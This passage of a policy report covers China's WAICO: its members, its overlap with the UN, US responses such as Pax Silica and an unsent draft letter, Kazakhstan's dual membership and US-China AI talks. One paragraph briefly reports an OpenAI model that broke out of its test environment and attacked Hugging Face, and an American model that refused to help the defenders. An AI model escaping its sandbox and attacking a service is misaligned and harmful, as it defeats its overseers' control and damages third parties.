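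WAICO could help gather that support. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. Standards may have become less urgent, though. In 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gave WAICO's three priorities as capacity-building, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, left open whether members would adopt Chinese-led standards anyway.

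Chinese suppliers could set standards without any vote. If a government buys a Chinese computing system, or local companies build their services on a Chinese model, engineers learn the supplier's tools, later purchases have to work with the existing equipment, and regulators write rules with that equipment in mind. The supplier's specifications then become a de facto standard. Basu noted that Huawei already held critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America.

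For models, the main evidence is usage. India's World cited figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. In the last week of June 2026, use of Chinese models there reached 25 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models process), 78% more than use of American models. But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its figures exclude people who use a company's own chatbot.

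Popularity alone does not lock users in, and lock-in is more plausible for networks and data centres than for models. Some Indian start-ups begin with American models and switch to Chinese ones to save money, so they could presumably switch back. India also stayed out of WAICO, which shows that Chinese models can spread without political alignment.

Early adoption could matter more for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. At the 2026 conference, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America found people still asking which standards should govern contact between agents from different countries. At the event, China released an initiative on trust and interoperability between agents. Participants in a Brookings dialogue the following week thought China and the United States might split over such standards.

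### Who joined WAICO

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed. Eight weeks later, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. The table uses ANTARA's list of original signatories and SESEC's regional grouping. Information on later signatures comes from a Chinese official notice in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

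| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
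| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The original 29 include China, so the 38th member must have joined separately. The Next Web reported the total of 38 about a month after the founding but did not name the new member.

Chatham House described all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, but Russia, Belarus and Serbia are not. None of the 37 named members belongs to the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. India sent a delegation to the conference but was the only one of the five countries in the original BRICS name not to sign. Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are not among the named members either, nor is Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the event. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals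 major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many of the governments present did not sign.

Basu's remark about support for new institutions was soon out of date, but his broader prediction that developing countries would not fully adopt China's state-centred vision still looks sound. Members can join for training or diplomatic influence without accepting Chinese ideas about control, and Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains. Signing is only a first step, and no member ratified until China did in November.

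Participants in the Brookings dialogue on 23 July described the launch as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said that it had few high-level signatories and few from Africa. The dialogue's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers cannot tell who made these points or what they knew about WAICO.

The remark about Africa is misleading. Ten of the 29 founders were African, and three more African countries signed the following week. Still, those 13 are only about a quarter of the 53 African countries with diplomatic relations with China. The point about rank has more support, at least for the later signatures. Two ministers, five ambassadors and a chargé d'affaires signed for the eight countries that joined at the end of July.

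"Optics" is too dismissive a word for a treaty that provides for a decision-making council and a secretariat. The participants' criticism of the commitments was better founded, because a thousand training places a year is a small programme for so many countries. They also suggested that China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomatic promises, and the download figures are consistent with that.

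Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote in DigiChina that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations had not been particularly successful, but that this offer was more attractive than most. She would not be convinced until a broader range of countries signed. WAICO's membership has since grown by almost a third but has not become much broader, since the eight named newcomers come from the same regions as the founders and none is a leading AI developer. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing planned to expand the organisation much further, mostly within the Global South.

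### Does WAICO compete with the United Nations?

WAICO is an independent organisation, although its founders wrote the purposes of the UN Charter into their agreement, so ANTARA's statement that WAICO exists "under the United Nations framework" is misleading. The UN has its own process. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, in Geneva ten days before the WAICO signing.

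Graylin set out two ways to understand the overlap. WAICO could be a rival, through which China sets standards and creates dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding. Or it could be a partner, since its plans for training, computing power and data closely match those for a global AI fund that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed. Graylin thought that China intended WAICO as a rival but that it would work as a partner in practice. He therefore advised Western governments to engage with it, for example as observers. Under the founding agreement, WAICO's council can grant observer status to any non-member state.

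His judgment about substance has good support. China has joined the UN's own network for building AI capacity, and WAICO's priorities include helping to carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The evidence on intentions is less direct. China clearly wants to gather countries in an organisation based in Shanghai, but that does not show that it wants the UN process to fail. If Basu is right that WAICO will coordinate members' positions, China needs UN negotiations where it can use those positions.

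Guterres attended the signing and welcomed the new body. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted him calling it a "natural development" of the governance initiative Xi announced in 2023. That phrase describes WAICO as an outgrowth of Chinese policy without endorsing it as the world's forum for AI. In the same speech, Guterres said a handful of countries could not govern the technology and every nation needed a seat at the table. Any state may apply to join WAICO, but most have not.

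He also had practical reasons to be friendly. The UN wants money and computing power for developing countries, and China can supply both. According to Caixin Global, he praised Chinese open-source models and called for mutually recognised governance standards, including rules on model testing and liability.

The UN process may be less durable than WAICO. Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, whereas WAICO will have a permanent headquarters. The New York session could be the first real chance to see whether WAICO's members negotiate as a group.

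## How did Washington and its allies respond, and did the meetings affect US-China talks on AI?

The American government mostly stayed away from Shanghai and built its own coalition. Its harshest response to WAICO was a draft letter telling partner governments they could not belong to both groups, but officials had not sent it by early November 2026. Many allies joined the American coalition, though a few had also taken part in the 2025 meeting. The United States and China agreed on new AI talks in 2026, but there is little sign that the Shanghai meetings led to them.

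### Who went to Shanghai

China's Foreign Ministry named no Americans among its foreign guests at the 2024 opening. The US government's absence was more noticeable in 2025. Paul Triolo, who attended a closed AI safety meeting the week of that year's event, told WIRED that the US government was missing and that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major American AI lab to send staff.

The prominent Americans who did come had left their old jobs. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, spoke at the main forum, and Craig Mundie, a former senior Microsoft executive, joined a panel there. Thome describes a longer-term decline in American representation. Henry Kissinger and Musk had spoken at earlier editions. None of the famous Western technologists and former officials from those years came in 2026, though researchers from American think tanks still did.

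Some allied governments were less wary. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Germany and South Korea attended the ministerial session, and that Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for AI, was a speaker at the conference. Attending did not commit the three countries to anything, and none of them was among the 29 that founded WAICO.

### What American officials said about global rules

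The White House published the US AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before China released its own plan, so it was not a reply to China's. The US AI Action Plan does address Chinese influence in international bodies, with the criticism that too many international efforts on AI had led to burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

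Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* summarised this as opposition to international bodies creating any framework for AI. The passage is milder. It supports joint work among like-minded countries and directs the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in international bodies to promote the American approach.

Officials later took a harder line. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, led the American delegation to India's AI summit in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He was criticizing the UN's Global Dialogue, which he accused of maintaining an atmosphere of fear, and did not mention the Shanghai meetings.

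He also offered developing countries help with adopting American AI systems. Several American finance agencies and a new World Bank fund would help them pay for the systems, and a branch of the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help install them. China was courting the same governments with training places and free models. Countries taking the American offer would buy American products in return, while the Chinese offer came with an organisation to join.

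In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told an Atlantic Council audience that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies". He left room for coordination on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but said the administration had not decided how to go about it. Washington still took part in the UN process that Kratsios had criticised. Tanner and colleagues report that it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to speak at the Geneva session in July.

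### The draft letter

The State Department launched Pax Silica, the American coalition on supply chains, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Ten more partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. At the same event, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

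WAICO was founded three weeks later. On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department was preparing to make partners choose (carried in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*). Officials had addressed the draft warning to the 35 signatories of the June statement, which are the United States and 34 foreign governments.

The officials described Pax Silica as a commitment that a country could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own," writing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft did not name China, and under its wording a government could still join WAICO and argue that the two sets of expectations do not conflict.

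The State Department had not sent the letter as of the latest reports. Reuters could not establish when it would be sent or whether officials would change it first. IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* described it as unsent on 18 August. On 9 September, Haidar (2026) wrote in *Experts*, a report for The Astana Times, that Washington had not decided whether to send it. Two months later, Alekeyev (2026) still called it unsent in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, an opinion article for the same paper. The department never publicly adopted the draft's position and refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

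Though unsent, the letter is the clearest case of the Shanghai meetings changing, or nearly changing, American policy. It was a reaction to an organisation with members, and two years of Chinese declarations on AI safety had drawn nothing comparable.

### Kazakhstan in both coalitions

Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew of that had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration and the accompanying AI statement in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO on 16 July, during President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to Shanghai.

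Kazakhstan needs technology from both China and the United States. A Chinese company, 01.AI, helped build its national language model, while Kazakh teachers use OpenAI's products under a national licence. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Its gallium and tungsten projects could reduce dependence on China but have not produced anything yet. If Pax Silica expelled Kazakhstan, it would therefore lose the kind of supplier it exists to recruit.

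On paper, a country can belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Pax Silica asks its members to screen investments and protect sensitive technology, but these commitments are not binding. WAICO's agreement is a treaty, but it is loosely worded and covers civilian cooperation, standards and safety. Kazakhstan's published summary of the treaty does not mention data sharing, access to computing power, procurement or controlled technology.

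A conflict could still arise in practice, for example if WAICO put Chinese equipment into a data centre that also used restricted American chips. Mining and refining uranium would raise few such problems. Helberg had made a similar distinction in January when asked about countries with close ties to China, including Kazakhstan, saying that minerals and chip manufacturing raised "different levels of sensitivity". The draft letter does not make this distinction and treats membership itself as the problem.

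US Assistant Secretary of State Paul Kapur appears to have complained about the double membership on a visit to Astana in late August. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), by Azattyq Asia, the Russian-language Central Asian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, attributes this account to the website Cronos.Asia. Kazakhstan's response is not public.

Kazakhstan's public behaviour did not change. On 18 August, four days after the leak, the heads of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its Kazakh counterpart agreed in Beijing to expand cooperation on AI, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Shortly afterwards, Tokayev told Xinhua that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure", and that his approach matched China's. The Times of Central Asia found no established connection between his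 remarks and the draft.

Tokayev also remained open to the Americans. According to Alekeyev, Kazakhstan offers Beijing its presence in an institution and Washington a platform for American norms. These include the Washington Model, a set of voluntary safety rules that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies signed at the White House on 29 September.

Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, predicted in The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026) that American pressure on Kazakhstan would fail. He said the two countries' minerals agreements gave them a reason to negotiate. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a consultant in Washington, told Azattyq Asia that Kazakhstan had probably not expected the Americans to object, and that pressure could easily backfire.

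Their prediction fits events so far, but the threat is untested because Washington has not formally made it. The leak may have had more effect on other governments. In November, Alekeyev still knew of only one country in both groups. American pressure could explain that, but so could a lack of interest, since the other Pax Silica members had also stayed out of WAICO in July, before the letter became known.

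### What the allies did

The European Union joined Pax Silica in June 2026, along with Germany, the Netherlands and Greece. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore are also members. Most of these governments expressed their views on AI governance in other forums. At the UN session in Geneva, Roberto Viola of the European Commission called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

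Japan had an interest in protecting its own project, the Hiroshima AI Process, a code of conduct and reporting scheme it launched in 2023 as chair of the G7. Officials updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in their texts a month later. India, which did not join WAICO, had hosted its own global summit in February.

In the same 2025 interview with WIRED, Triolo had instead forecast that, without US involvement, a coalition led jointly by China, Singapore, Britain and the EU would drive the work on guardrails for frontier AI.

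Little that followed looks like such a coalition. Britain was an unlikely candidate because in February 2025 it had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which China signed. The EU was loosening its AI Act and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Singapore and the EU both joined Pax Silica, but that is a supply-chain agreement and would not stop them from working with China on safety.

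The forecast also underestimated what Washington would do. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Both arrangements are voluntary, but they cover most of the leading American developers. By the summer of 2026 Triolo himself was looking to US-China talks for progress on guardrails.

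### Did the meetings lead to talks?

The American and Chinese governments took four main steps on AI between 2024 and 2026. The table lists each step with the evidence for a link to the Shanghai meetings.

| Date | Step | Evidence on a link with the Shanghai meetings |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First government talks on AI, in Geneva | The talks came two months before the first High-Level Meeting |
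| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The White House credited the Geneva talks and two UN resolutions |
| September 2026 | Agreement on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Preparations for a dialogue had begun before the July 2026 meeting ended |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | China repeated a phrase about human control that it had used since 2023 |

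The Geneva talks cannot have resulted from the High-Level Meeting, because Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to hold them. At the talks, American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions.

In its account of the leaders' meeting in Lima, the White House said the nuclear statement built on the "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI and the two countries' support for each other's resolutions at the UN General Assembly. It did not cite the Shanghai Declaration, which deals with AI in general and has no provision on nuclear weapons. An indirect link is possible, because the General Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution on 1 July 2024, three days before the Shanghai conference opened, and both were part of the same diplomatic campaign. But the United States gave its support in New York and could have done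 so without the conference.

The meetings' effect on the September 2026 agreement is harder to judge. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the US announced the dialogue and the incident channel after a US-China summit. Two months earlier, Xi had spoken in Shanghai of AI escaping human control.

The speech may have made it easier for Chinese officials to discuss the subject, but it did not start the US-China dialogue. Just after the conference, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group described the dialogue in DigiChina as "still taking shape". Triolo also treated the September talks as already planned, and neither writer credited the conference with producing them.

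A security incident that summer also gave both governments a practical reason to want a direct way to contact each other, whatever their leaders said at conferences. Triolo mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Kristy Loke, writing in the same collection by Graylin and colleagues, the defenders turned to a Chinese open-weight model after an American one refused to help.

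Even less is clear about the talks in Shenzhen. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Li Qiang had made the same point in Shanghai in 2025, but this doesn't show that the conference influenced the talks, because the point was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that neither government's written statement included this.

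### Shanghai as a place for unofficial contact

The conference had a more direct role in bringing together people who do not negotiate for governments. In 2025 it gave several well-connected Americans access to senior Chinese officials. Schmidt and Mundie joined Geoffrey Hinton at his meeting with Shanghai's party secretary. On stage, Schmidt proposed red lines for AI, personnel exchanges and work to keep dangerous technology from spreading. Harry Shum, another former Microsoft executive, wanted the two sides to build trust through regular channels on specific topics.

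The Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop that week that dealt only with AI crises. Participants came from China, Europe, Asia and both Americas, and worked in companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations. Concordia AI's account lists no participants from national governments and includes no conclusions or agreed text.

Fourteen months later the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is close to what the workshop was about. The workshop may have influenced the agreement, since officials who need a proposal sometimes use ideas from earlier private meetings. But rival powers have had crisis hotlines since the Cold War, and negotiators could easily have thought of one without the workshop. The workshop's Chatham House rule makes its influence harder to establish. Confirming it would require someone involved in the 2026 negotiations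 to say that they had drawn on the workshop.

Alvin Wang Graylin heard a more developed version of the idea at the 2026 conference. Speakers in a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence suggested that the United States and China could agree on what counts as an incident, how to report one and which thresholds make one serious, without needing a common rulebook. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reduced the danger of collisions between the American and Soviet navies while the two countries remained enemies. Several people also told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

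### Could Washington carry out an agreement?

Lu and Triolo both saw an opening for US-China talks. Lu thought safety might be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests were beginning to overlap. Triolo was hopeful about the science of evaluation, because both countries have to work out how to test increasingly autonomous systems and China now had institutions that could hold talks with their American counterparts.

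Graylin also favoured cooperation but thought the main obstacle was in Washington. He wrote that the United States had neither a structure for carrying out a technical arrangement with China nor a domestic political coalition to sustain one. His Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the Americans would keep their word, and several remarked that AI diplomacy had no figure like Kissinger whom both sides respected.

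The way Washington divides the work on AI supports the first half of his objection. The government's expertise in testing models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Trump's June order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of early access to models and gave the institute only a consultative role. Chinese evaluators who wanted to compare methods would therefore be dealing with an office that has little say over policy. The September agreement created a forum for talks, which is part of what Graylin thought was missing, but a forum also needs people with the authority to carry out its decisions.

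The political coalition looks harder to build. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai most often asked for Chinese companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists. He suggested trying this conditionally with a few non-sensitive firms, alongside a shared vocabulary for incidents and tests that both countries would recognise. In early December 2026, however, members of Congress were considering tighter controls on AI chips as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).
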